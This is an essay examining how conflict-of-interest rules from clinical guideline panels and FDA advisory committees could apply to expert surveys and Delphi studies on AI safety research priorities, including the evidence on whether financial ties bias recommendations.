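# Conflict-of-interest rules from clinical guideline panels, applied to surveys of AI safety experts

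## How guideline panels and AI safety expert surveys work

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. The group that writes it from medical evidence is called a guideline panel, or a guideline development group at the World Health Organization (WHO). Many panel members have income, research or posts that a recommendation could help or harm, so medical organisations have written rules on conflicts of interest. Under the usual rules, members declare their interests, step aside from questions related to them, and work under a chair who has no conflict of interest.

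Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now give a similar kind of advice. Funders and governments want to know which risks are most serious and which research deserves funding, and they often use surveys and panels of experts to find out. Many of these experts work for, or take funding from, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Survey organisers seldom apply any conflict-of-interest rules. They could borrow rules from medicine, but those rules were written for a particular procedure and make little sense without it.

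### From a clinical question to a recommendation

WHO's guideline on preventing bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, the tubes that run into a large vein near the heart, is one example of a clinical guideline. The organisation producing a guideline first sets the scope and picks the panel. Most panels have 10 to 20 members from three to five disciplines, according to *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. Some members treat the patients the guideline covers. Others are methodologists, who specialise in reviewing evidence and framing recommendations and don't need special knowledge of catheters. Some panels also include patients or carers.

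The panel then breaks the scope into questions that a search of the medical literature can answer. Each question names a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. For example, does an antiseptic dressing lower the rate of bloodstream infection in hospital patients with a central venous catheter, compared with a plain dressing? A review team then conducts a systematic review, in which it looks for every relevant study, appraises each one and combines the results where the studies are similar enough.

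WHO and many other guideline developers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for the next steps, which are rating the evidence and moving from evidence to a recommendation. Reviewers first rate their certainty in the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. In the standard scheme, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with one another, or include too few patients to estimate the effect precisely. The panel then decides which way to recommend, and how strongly. WHO lists four main factors that influence the strength of a recommendation: the quality of the evidence, the values and preferences that people attach to the outcomes, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources needed. A strong recommendation means that nearly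 everyone in the population should get the intervention, while a conditional one allows patients and doctors to choose differently.

These steps require judgment. Two panels could read the same review of dressings and make different recommendations because one gives more weight to cost. The Institute of Medicine committee separated the technical work of reviewing evidence from the work of interpreting it and of reaching consensus, and noted that researchers had studied the last two far less. Members' interests have the most room to influence those two stages, but they can also influence much earlier ones. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of panel members, the scope and the key questions among the vulnerable steps.

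### Who wrote the conflict rules, and who has to follow them

A panel could fill in every GRADE table correctly even if all its members were paid consultants to the dressing's manufacturer. The GRADE papers on moving from evidence to decisions include some short advice on conflicts of interest, but a panel has to look elsewhere for a full set of rules.

Two reports by the Institute of Medicine supplied much of the vocabulary. The 2009 report defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as sound advice to patients. The 2011 report turned the idea into standards for guidelines. Its committee had reason to think the field needed them. In one study of 431 guidelines by specialty societies, 67 percent gave no information about the professionals on the panel, so readers could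 not check for conflicts. The Institute could only advise the societies that write guidelines, and the committee expected its standards to be pilot tested and to change with experience.

WHO's rules are more binding, but only within WHO. Norris's *WHO handbook for guideline development* (second edition, 2014) covers how to collect and manage experts' declarations of interest. A standing committee develops WHO's guideline procedures and approves the resulting guidelines, so a WHO team cannot simply ignore the procedures. WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page listed an update of the handbook as under development in 2025, but in June 2026 WHO was still offering the second edition, with extra chapters online.

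The Guidelines International Network, a worldwide association of guideline developers, published nine principles on conflicts of interest in 2015. They are also voluntary, but one Canadian medical journal has required every guideline submitted since 2020 to follow them. In France, the law requires everyone who works on a health guideline to declare their interests, and a person who fails to declare a relevant one risks up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

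Elsewhere, a panel's obligations mostly depend on the manual of the organisation that convened it, and these manuals vary a good deal. Xun and colleagues compared 54 conflict policies from manuals collected up to September 2021. All 54 required members to disclose their interests, but only 35 covered what to do about a conflict once it was found, and only 19 defined the term. These counts don't measure how closely panels follow the written policies.

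### Asking AI safety experts

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure. A guideline panel judges evidence that other people have gathered, so a sceptical reader can check its recommendation against the systematic review. AI safety often has little such evidence. No trial can show which catastrophe is most likely in the next five years, so the experts' judgement has to serve as the evidence. This difference matters a great deal for conflicts of interest, because a reader who suspects bias in the experts' judgement has no separate evidence to check it against.

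The simplest procedure is a survey that each expert fills in once. The Delphi method adds further rounds, with anonymous feedback between them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts. In September 2025 the experts rated AI risks and could give reasons. In October they saw the whole group's ratings and anonymized reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to eminent colleagues or to the majority, and the feedback lets them clear up misunderstandings, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real. Delphi is now a familiar method in the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future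 of AI from the decade to 2024.

### The 2025 research-priorities survey

In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a one-round survey to find out which technical research on AI reliability and security would reduce the most harm for the money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues drew up a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories, starting from a published overview of the field and revising the list after talking with about 15 experts. They excluded governance and policy work.

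Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about each area in those categories, on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that investing about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

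The survey team invited the first authors and some co-authors of key publications in each research area. They added names from further literature searches and from people who knew the niche areas. They invited 515 researchers, 45 of them late in the survey to fill thin categories. Of those invited, 53 rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3 percent (the paper gives 10.6).

The survey's 53 respondents gave 546 assessments across 105 areas, or about five per area. Twenty-nine areas received too few ratings to rank, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new capabilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. All three importance ratings were fives. If one of those three people had answered "neutral" instead, the average importance rating would have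 dropped to 4.33 and the score to about 18.4, moving the area from first place to sixth. Some other results are better supported. For example, 16 people rated detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, and they largely agreed. But in much of the ranking, a single respondent with a stake in the outcome could move an area several places.

The survey data are not enough to determine whether any respondents had a conflict of interest. Questions about background were optional, and 43 of the 53 respondents answered them. About half of those 43 were academics, and most of the rest came from industry or non-profit organisations. More than a quarter had industry research jobs, and one person worked mainly for a government. The form had a single box for industry, so an employee of a frontier developer and an employee of a small security firm would have ticked the same one. It had no questions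 about employers' names, shareholdings or research funding.

O'Brien and colleagues name no funder for the survey and make no declaration of interests. IAPS states that it accepts nothing from for-profit organisations and is funded by philanthropic grants and individual donations, so by its own account no frontier developer paid the organisers. One donor is Open Philanthropy, which gave $828,049 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024*, 2024) and $2,916,898 (*Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support*, undated). Both grants were for the think tank's general costs, and neither notice mentions the survey. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy was also funding research in several of the areas that the respondents rated. Nothing suggests that this changed a score, but a guideline developer who followed the 2011 standards would have had to explain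 the funding publicly.

O'Brien and colleagues do not discuss conflicts of interest as such, but they acknowledge that experts may have favoured their own research and that they could not check this because the answers were anonymous. They had hoped to spread any such bias evenly by asking respondents to rate only their own areas. For future surveys, they suggest sampling more broadly, or recording each respondent's specialty and using it in the analysis. By medical standards, the problem starts earlier, with the invitations. The Institute of Medicine counts authorship of a publication directly related to a recommendation as an intellectual conflict, and people were invited to this survey mainly because they had written a key publication. Inviting them is defensible because they know the area best, but it affects how to read the results. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one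 research direction both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, though one would expect roughly the same result from researchers who had just learned that their answers would help to guide funding.

Elsewhere in the paper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may gain from understating what its models can do, so the major companies may invest too little in detecting hidden capabilities. They do not ask whether the same incentive could bias the ratings that company employees give. The answers were also meant to influence policy, and IAPS's *Expert Survey* summary urges Congress and federal agencies to consider publicly funding the most promising areas.

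The 2026 exercises are larger, and the companies' interest in them is easier to see. Saeri and colleagues assembled a panel that rated 24 risks and placed the highest responsibility for addressing them on general-purpose AI developers and on governments and other rule-makers. According to the study's declaration, some panellists may themselves hold positions in organisations with a commercial interest in AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, is an agreed text without ratings, and its more than 100 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a standing panel of experts and questions the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their minds, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting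 and Scenario Analysis* describes.

The medical rules were written for panels of a dozen or so named people who meet, argue over a systematic review and settle on a recommendation under a chair. Survey respondents never meet, the organisers may not know their names, and their answers are averaged. A rule that members with a conflict leave the room for the vote therefore can't be applied directly, though organisers could keep certain items off certain people's forms. Which of the medical rules fit a survey of experts whose employers have a stake in the answers?

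## What counts as a conflict of interest

Organisers can't apply any of these rules until they decide which ties count as conflicts, and medicine has no single definition. *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* (Morciano, Basevi et al., 2016) compared 19 policies from guideline organisations. Six didn't define a conflict of interest, and the definitions in the rest varied widely. According to one Colombian manual, a conflict is evident when someone chooses the option that benefits them over the ethical one, which would mean that no conflict is evident until someone has already done something wrong.

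### Circumstances, not misconduct

The Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition avoids this problem. It has three parts: the primary interest, the secondary interest and the risk of undue influence. "Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest", the second chapter of the Institute's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, explains the committee's reasoning.

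The primary interest is whatever the expert has agreed to serve. For a doctor, it is usually the patient's welfare. For a member of a WHO panel, Norris writes, it is producing recommendations that improve people's health. For someone answering an AI safety survey, it is a sound judgement on the question. Secondary interests are everything else the expert stands to gain or lose, including money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, students or colleagues. Most of them are respectable, such as a researcher's wish for a grant, and the committee objected only to letting them outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

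Because the definition requires only a risk, a researcher who owns shares in a frontier developer has a conflict of interest even if she rates every item honestly. Organisers can therefore conclude that an expert's situation creates a conflict without judging her character. If the shares do distort her ratings, the committee would treat the case mainly as a different offense, such as scientific misconduct, which would need different procedures.

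The committee thought experts missed the point when they said, as they often do, that they would never let money influence them. Outsiders can rarely work out what motivated a decision, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The committee also disagreed with experts who ask people to judge their conclusions and ignore their finances. It argued that most people affected by a medical decision can't assess it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. This argument is even stronger for AI safety surveys, since nobody can check a rating of a future catastrophe in time to be of use.

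The definition leaves a large gap because the committee gave no number for how much influence is "undue". It thought this depends on the context, and it wanted each policy to specify which relationships count so that experts aren't left with a vague instruction to avoid undue influence.

### The independent observer

Under the American Thoracic Society's policy (2009), a conflict of interest exists when someone's private interests diverge from their professional obligations so far that "an independent observer might reasonably question" whether personal gain motivates their decisions. Gain includes academic advancement and standing in the community as well as money. Schünemann, Al-Ansary and Forland, in *Guidelines International Network*, quote this definition from the society, which represents lung and critical care medicine, at the start of their principles.

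This version is easier to use because organisers don't have to estimate a risk. They can describe the tie to a sensible person with no stake in the matter and see whether that person questions it. Choosing the person is hard, though. Someone who knows little about AI might distrust every company employee on every question. Someone who has worked in AI safety for years might find nothing odd in a tie that half of her colleagues share.

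The 2009 committee similarly warned that if policies forbid even the appearance of a conflict, people can be accused over circumstances that look suspicious only to the uninformed. The Thoracic Society's word "reasonably" partly guards against this. WHO uses both approaches. Its handbook repeats the Institute's definition, while its declaration form covers any interest that others might reasonably perceive as affecting an expert's objectivity. Norris nevertheless tells WHO staff to avoid the phrases "potential conflict" and "perceived conflict", because a conflict is real even when its effect is uncertain.

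### Seven kinds of interest

Akl, Hakoum and colleagues (2022) analysed 23 published definitions of conflict of interest and then wrote their own in *A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest*. Under their definition, a conflict exists when a past, current or expected interest creates a significant risk of inappropriately influencing someone carrying out "a specific duty". They preferred "duty" to the older term "primary interest", which they found unintuitive.

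Two of the changes matter for AI surveys. Because a conflict is now tied to a specific duty, the same shares can create a conflict on one survey question but not on another. Including expected interests also covers people who hope to receive something but haven't yet. Akl and colleagues also sorted interests into seven types, four individual and three institutional. They developed these types for health research, but each has a plausible equivalent in AI safety.

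| Type of interest | Possible example in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Individual, direct financial benefit | Salary, shares, fees or a research grant from a frontier developer |
| Individual, financial benefit through professional status | A consultant who sells safety testing rates the value of safety testing |
| Individual, intellectual | A researcher rates a method that she has defended in print |
| Individual, personal | Political or philosophical beliefs about technology |
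| Institutional, direct financial benefit | A university laboratory receives money from a developer |
| Institutional, benefit through more services | A testing organisation would win contracts if governments required tests |
| Institutional, non-financial | A think tank campaigns for a particular AI policy |

Financial conflicts include money from companies, but the Institute of Medicine committee of 2011 also counted research grants from governments, foundations and other non-profit bodies, which it called noncommercial. An intellectual conflict comes from academic work that may attach someone to a point of view. An institutional conflict comes from the interests of the expert's employer, but only if the expert knows about them. The committee's example was patient representatives whose advocacy organisations take money directly from industry. A professor who doesn't know that her university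 holds shares in an AI developer doesn't have an institutional conflict in this sense.

Akl and colleagues suggest judging whether an interest on this list is a conflict by its relevance to the duty, its nature, its size and how recent it is. A fee for a talk about the drug under review matters more than one for a talk about a different drug, and a payment last month matters more than one five years ago. They leave the thresholds to each organisation and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework.

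### How serious is it?

Conflicts of interest vary in severity. WHO uses two measures from the 2009 report, which are how likely an interest is to unduly influence the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Many guideline organisations have no such measures. Only four of the 19 policies that Morciano and colleagues studied had criteria for deciding whether an interest was a conflict and how severe the risk was.

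The likelihood of influence depends partly on the value of the interest. The National Academies committee would generally compare a payment with the normal income of people in the profession, and would worry more about money that raises someone's own income than about money for a department under institutional oversight. It didn't dismiss small gifts, which can sustain a relationship and influence people without their noticing. The length and closeness of the relationship also matter. Norris contrasts a single presentation for a company with long-term employment there. The likelihood of influence also depends on how much freedom the person has in making the decision. The lead investigator of a clinical trial, for example, makes many hidden choices that a laboratory technician doesn't.

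The committee judged the possible harm by what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone holds the decision-maker to account. Guidelines have high stakes and affect many people, since one recommendation can shape the care of millions of patients. Independent review lowers the concern, provided the reviewers have no conflicts.

An anonymous AI safety survey does badly on several of these measures. A respondent choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree" has almost complete discretion, because there is no standard method for choosing and she doesn't have to defend her answer to anyone. Averaging offers some protection in a study with hundreds of raters, but very little when only a handful rate an item.

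### The dispute over intellectual conflicts

Almost everyone agrees that company money can create a conflict. Whether a strong opinion can do so is much more contentious.

In 2010, Guyatt and colleagues defined intellectual conflicts of interest as academic activities that could attach someone to a specific point of view and so unduly affect their judgement about a specific recommendation. The Institute of Medicine and WHO adopted this wording. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, has had a similar category called non-financial interests. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of NICE's guideline programme, reports that these included a clear opinion reached through one's own research, a public statement that others could reasonably interpret as prejudicial, and office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the topic.

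Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think that counting nonfinancial interests as conflicts stretches the term too far. They begin with *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case about a lifelong smoker. The judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. If any conviction can count as a conflict, a court can end up trusting a company's paid experts over unpaid ones. Bero and Grundy point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, and argue that lumping all interests together makes conflicts harder to manage. They want organisers to handle other interests through a separate strategy that aims for fair representation and accountability.

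Some of this disagreement is about labels. A training handout from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, reproduces a later chart by Grundy and colleagues. The chart lists employment, income from a particular procedure, sales of books based on one's own research, and unpaid relationships with companies as "material" interests. Policies often treat interests like these as non-financial, although people can clearly gain from them. If they are counted as financial, the remaining dispute is mostly about belief, loyalty and reputation.

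Defenders of the wider category reply that non-financial interests can also bias judgement. *Understanding “interests”* concedes that researchers have studied these interests less, but cites growing evidence of problems, including conflicts involving career advancement, status and the wish to get along with other people. *Beyond Money* discusses doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide a treatment. It argues that doctors' moral commitments may be a stronger source of conflict than money, because their integrity and their recognition among like-minded colleagues depend on them.

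The evidence doesn't settle whether intellectual interests should count as conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) says that the case against intellectual conflicts is limited and rests largely on one review of breast cancer screening guidelines. Guyatt had helped to define the category thirteen years earlier. The category can also be misapplied. Akl and colleagues mention several cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is thought to have kept people off its panels over supposed intellectual conflicts when their positions were not favourable to industry. They advise more caution with intellectual and personal interests than with financial ones.

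Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument for AI safety surveys, at least when the category is defined broadly. If writing a key publication creates a conflict, nearly every respondent to the 2025 survey had one, and the label no longer helps organisers tell respondents apart. But defenders of the broad category are right that a person can have a great deal to lose besides money. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes a suggestion by the legal scholar Marc Rodwin that may help, which is to use the legal terms "incentives" and "conflicting loyalties". These terms direct attention to what might influence a person. Organisers could ask what a respondent would lose by giving a different answer to a particular item. A researcher who has built a career on an opinion may lose a lot by changing it, while one who holds it because the evidence persuaded her loses nothing.

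### The ties of AI safety experts

The simplest way to classify AI researchers is by employer. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) did this for research on language technology in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They hold that an academic researcher who also has a company affiliation has a conflict by definition, and they counted every paper with at least one industry-affiliated author. They call this measure strict and say others are plausible. It is also crude for AI safety, because it groups OpenAI employees with Uber employees and misses a professor who owns shares in OpenAI but lists only her university.

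Salary is the most visible tie. The company employees who contributed to the Singapore Consensus each have a direct financial interest and a close relationship with their employer that usually lasts years. Some will also know of unpublished test results they have promised not to reveal. That resembles what the 2009 committee called a conflict of obligation, in which a person has two duties that require different actions, and it would remain even if the employee didn't care about her pay.

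Shares deserve separate treatment because their value rises and falls with the company's prospects, while a salary mostly stays the same. People can also keep shares after leaving the job. An employee of Google or Meta can sell shares on a stock exchange, but someone with shares in a private developer generally has to wait for the company to allow a sale or list its shares. In the meantime, the company may have other ways to put pressure on her. In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and released former employees from them. While the terms were in force, former employees had a financial reason not to criticise the company, regardless of whether criticism would affect the share price.

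Developers also pay people who don't work for them. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the safety of very capable AI, along with one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. Half of each fellowship is a stipend, which is personal income. A grant to a university laboratory is also an institutional interest, and it is less worrying if the university has checked that the sponsor can't control the data or block publication.

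Free computing and model access would count as "nonmonetary support" under the scheme of Akl and colleagues, who note that the Institute of Medicine's 2009 list of relationships to disclose omitted this category. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use its models, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. The sums are small, but how much researchers depend on the support can matter more than its dollar value. Bosten and Kleinberg argue that the growing need for data and computing power makes language research dependent on industry and leaves universities vulnerable.

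Foundation grants create a less direct tie. Open Philanthropy, which funded research in some of the areas rated in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher who takes no company money may therefore still depend on a donor with a stake in a developer. Under the 2011 committee's definition, her grant is a noncommercial financial interest. It probably gives her little reason to favour Anthropic, since she doesn't get richer when its shares rise, although the foundation's donors might then have more to give. The grant gives her a far stronger reason to rate highly the kind of research the foundation likes to fund.

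The hope of a future job is the hardest tie to document. The best figures come from medicine, where Akl and colleagues cite a study of 55 experts who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs for the FDA. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for biopharmaceutical companies. This doesn't show that any of them favoured a future employer, and companies may want people who understand drug approval. But a doctoral student in AI safety is in much the same position as those reviewers. Bosten and Kleinberg list access to future employees among the things companies gain from working with universities, and Anthropic has hired researchers from its own fellowship programme.

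### Four hard cases

Consider a researcher who left a frontier developer two years ago, now works at a university and still has shares she hasn't been able to sell. Under all the definitions, she has a conflict on any question that could affect the company's value, such as whether governments should require outside tests before a model's release. Bero and Grundy would agree, because her interest is financial. It is also a current interest, even though she has left the company. How serious the conflict is depends on what the shares are worth compared with her salary, and for an early employee of a successful developer they could be worth many times as much. She may have no conflict when she rates abstract mathematics with no bearing on the company's costs or sales. Hers is the clearest of the four cases, but a survey that asked only about current employment would record her as an academic.

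The academic with free model credits is harder to classify. She has received something of value, so Akl and colleagues would list an interest, but an independent observer would probably not be concerned about $500 of credits for a finished project. If the developer also lets her study an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, and her next three papers need that access, her conflict is serious on survey items that might embarrass the company. She could buy credits at the normal price, but she can't get special access anywhere else, and the developer can withdraw it. On whether developers should give outside researchers more access, her interest is opposed to the company's, because she would benefit from a yes.

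A researcher who rates the field she founded has a financial interest as well as an intellectual one. The 2025 survey asked what roughly $10 million more would achieve in each area, and an area's founder would be an obvious candidate for some of that money. Akl and colleagues describe a close parallel in medicine, where panel members might vote for a strong recommendation in the hope of later studying how it works in practice. Organisers can therefore recognise her conflict without taking a side in the dispute over intellectual conflicts. Guyatt and colleagues would count her intellectual interest as a conflict, and so would the Institute of Medicine, which includes anyone whose work a recommendation would fundamentally jeopardise or enhance, while Bero and Grundy would call it an interest but not a conflict. Her conflict is modest if the field has hundreds of researchers and the survey has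 dozens of raters, but severe if she leads one of the field's two laboratories and is one of four people rating it.

The last case is a critic known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Thoracic Society's test covers her because it includes community standing, and NICE's covers her because it includes public statements. For Bero and Grundy, her warnings alone create no conflict. If she earns much of her income from books and lectures about the danger, they could count that income without judging her opinions. Even if she earns nothing from it, she might find it painful to tell her followers that the danger is smaller than she thought. The argument in *Beyond Money* about recognition within a group fits her well, but it fits equally well a scientist who has spent years telling the public that such fears are absurd. A rule that covered only one of them would just select for an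 opinion, which some people believe was the FDA's mistake. In an anonymous Delphi study, both can change their ratings between rounds without anyone finding out, so their reputations are fairly safe. Anonymity doesn't offer similar protection to the former employee, whose shares could lose value if the published result leads to stricter rules.

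## Whether conflicts change what experts recommend

Medical organisations began writing conflict rules before anyone had measured whether conflicts change guidelines. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, searched the literature up to March 2011 and found 12 studies. Industry ties were common among guideline authors, but the only evidence that they affected recommendations came from individual cases in which a guideline matched its authors' financial interests. In one survey, 7 percent of guideline authors believed their own ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19 percent believed ties had influenced their colleagues' recommendations. This gap is a reason not to rely on experts' judgement of their own independence, although both figures could be accurate, since several authors may have had the same colleague in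 mind.

Researchers have since tried to measure the effect directly, usually by comparing people who have industry ties with people who don't.

### Recommendations by authors with industry ties

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 21 studies, published between 1998 and 2019, that compared recommendations about drugs or devices made with and without conflicts of interest. The studies covered clinical guidelines, reports of committees that advise drug regulators, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarise research without searching for it systematically.

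For each type of document, Nejstgaard and colleagues calculated a relative risk. They took the share that favoured the drug or device among documents with financial conflicts, and divided it by the share among documents without them. A relative risk of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Type of document | Number pooled | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
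| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Guidelines with financial conflicts were about 26 percent more likely to favour the product. In nine such guidelines, a reader would expect to find roughly one more favourable recommendation than in nine without conflicts.

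The ratio for all four types together is also 1.26, but only the combined result rules out a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. For guidelines, that range includes 1 and even, as Lima and colleagues point out, ratios at which conflicts make a favourable recommendation slightly less likely. The combined interval starts at 1.09.

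The guideline and combined results differ only in precision. Statisticians calculate these intervals on a logarithmic scale, where no effect is 0 and a ratio of 1.26 is about 0.23. The published intervals imply a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) of about 0.15 for guidelines and 0.07 for the combined analysis. An estimate must be about two standard errors from 0 to rule out no effect. The guideline estimate is 1.5 standard errors from 0, and the combined estimate is more than three.

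The guideline result is therefore not evidence that guidelines are immune to conflicts. But the combined result gets most of its precision from documents that aren't guidelines, and Nejstgaard and colleagues added that analysis after planning the others. The combined result is informative about guidelines only if conflicts affect editorials and guidelines in much the same way.

The quality of the underlying studies is a bigger problem. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated 20 of the 21 as methodologically inadequate, and 15 didn't deal properly with confounding, where some other difference between the documents explains the result. Many compared documents about different drugs, or about the same drug in different patients. If a cancer drug works very well, its maker can afford to hire many specialists as consultants, and those specialists would recommend the drug anyway. Financial ties would then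 be associated with favourable recommendations even if the money influenced nobody. Seven of the studies also had authors with financial conflicts of their own.

Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, another version of the same review, advises patients and doctors to use, where possible, guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts. This is a sensible precaution even if the effect isn't exactly 26 percent, because choosing such a guideline usually has little downside for the reader.

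### Votes on the same drug

The FDA's advisory committees allow a fairer comparison because members with and without industry ties vote on the same drug after hearing the same evidence. When Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled 17,816 individual votes from three studies, members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). If 60 percent of members without ties voted for a drug, about 68 percent of members with ties would do so. But the individual studies have conflicting findings on which ties matter and even on whether ties make members more favourable.

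Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, went through transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, and the team analysed these votes in six ways. Meetings with a higher proportion of conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug. At the level of individual votes, the result depended on the company:

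- Members with ties to the drug's maker were 0.74 times as likely as others to vote for it, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39 and only 11 meetings could be used.
- Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug (1.12 to 1.28).
- Members with either kind of tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for it (1.03 to 1.17).

It is odd that members with ties to a competitor favoured the drug, because being paid by a rival company should give them a reason to vote against it. A second method produced the same result. Lurie and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of votes in which these members voted like their unconflicted colleagues at the same meeting. The expected number of favourable votes was 29.5, and 95 percent of the simulations gave between 23.5 and 34.5. The members actually cast 36. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a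 generally favourable attitude to industry. The FDA may also have screened out members with the strongest ties to the drug's maker.

The team then recalculated the votes without conflicted members. Excluding everyone with any conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no exclusion would have changed a result. Some of the shift is arithmetic and doesn't reveal bias. If ten members vote unanimously for a drug and two have conflicts, removing those two cuts the margin from ten to eight, and the analysis included unanimous meetings. The less favourable votes were only calculated, although the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report describes them as having happened when members stepped aside.

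Lurie's team worked at Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so the team had an interest in the subject too, but it reported a weak effect. The team also mentions a vote with a much larger difference, held in 2005, outside the study period, on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The average effect can therefore be small even if the effect at a particular meeting is large, although newspapers are more likely to notice that meeting than one where the ties made no difference.

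*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This period includes the years Lurie and colleagues studied, so the two studies aren't independent. Pham-Kanter reported odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a favourable vote with those for members without ties, and which look larger than relative risks when such votes are common. For members whose only ties were to the drug's sponsor, the odds ratio was 1.49 (p = 0.03). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, it was 1.16 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.48). For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, it was 4.97 (p = 0.005). If 60 percent of members without ties vote for the sponsor, these ratios mean that about 69, 64 and 88 percent of the three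 groups do.

Having more ties may not make a member more biased. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned against simply counting them. Payments from rival companies might offset each other, or experts whom several companies want to hire might depend less on any one of them. But the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak, because a rough calculation from the published p-values shows that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is well within the range of chance. The advisory-board estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value that implies an interval from about 1.6 to 15. Members who advise only the sponsor probably favour it, but the size of the effect is unknown and could be large.

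Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members who had conflicts under the FDA's own narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader measure were significantly less likely to. Whether conflicts seem to push a committee toward or away from approval therefore depends on what counts as a conflict.

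An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also examined a law that in effect kept financially conflicted members off the committees. It reports that average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval rose. If ties to drug companies were the main reason for favourable votes, removing members with those ties should have reduced votes for approval.

Financial interests may also be smaller than they appear on a disclosure form. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found weak or statistically insignificant changes in the share prices of companies that committee meetings were supposed to affect. A member with shares in such a company might gain very little from her vote. This argument doesn't apply to consulting work, which a company can stop offering to a member who votes against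 its interests.

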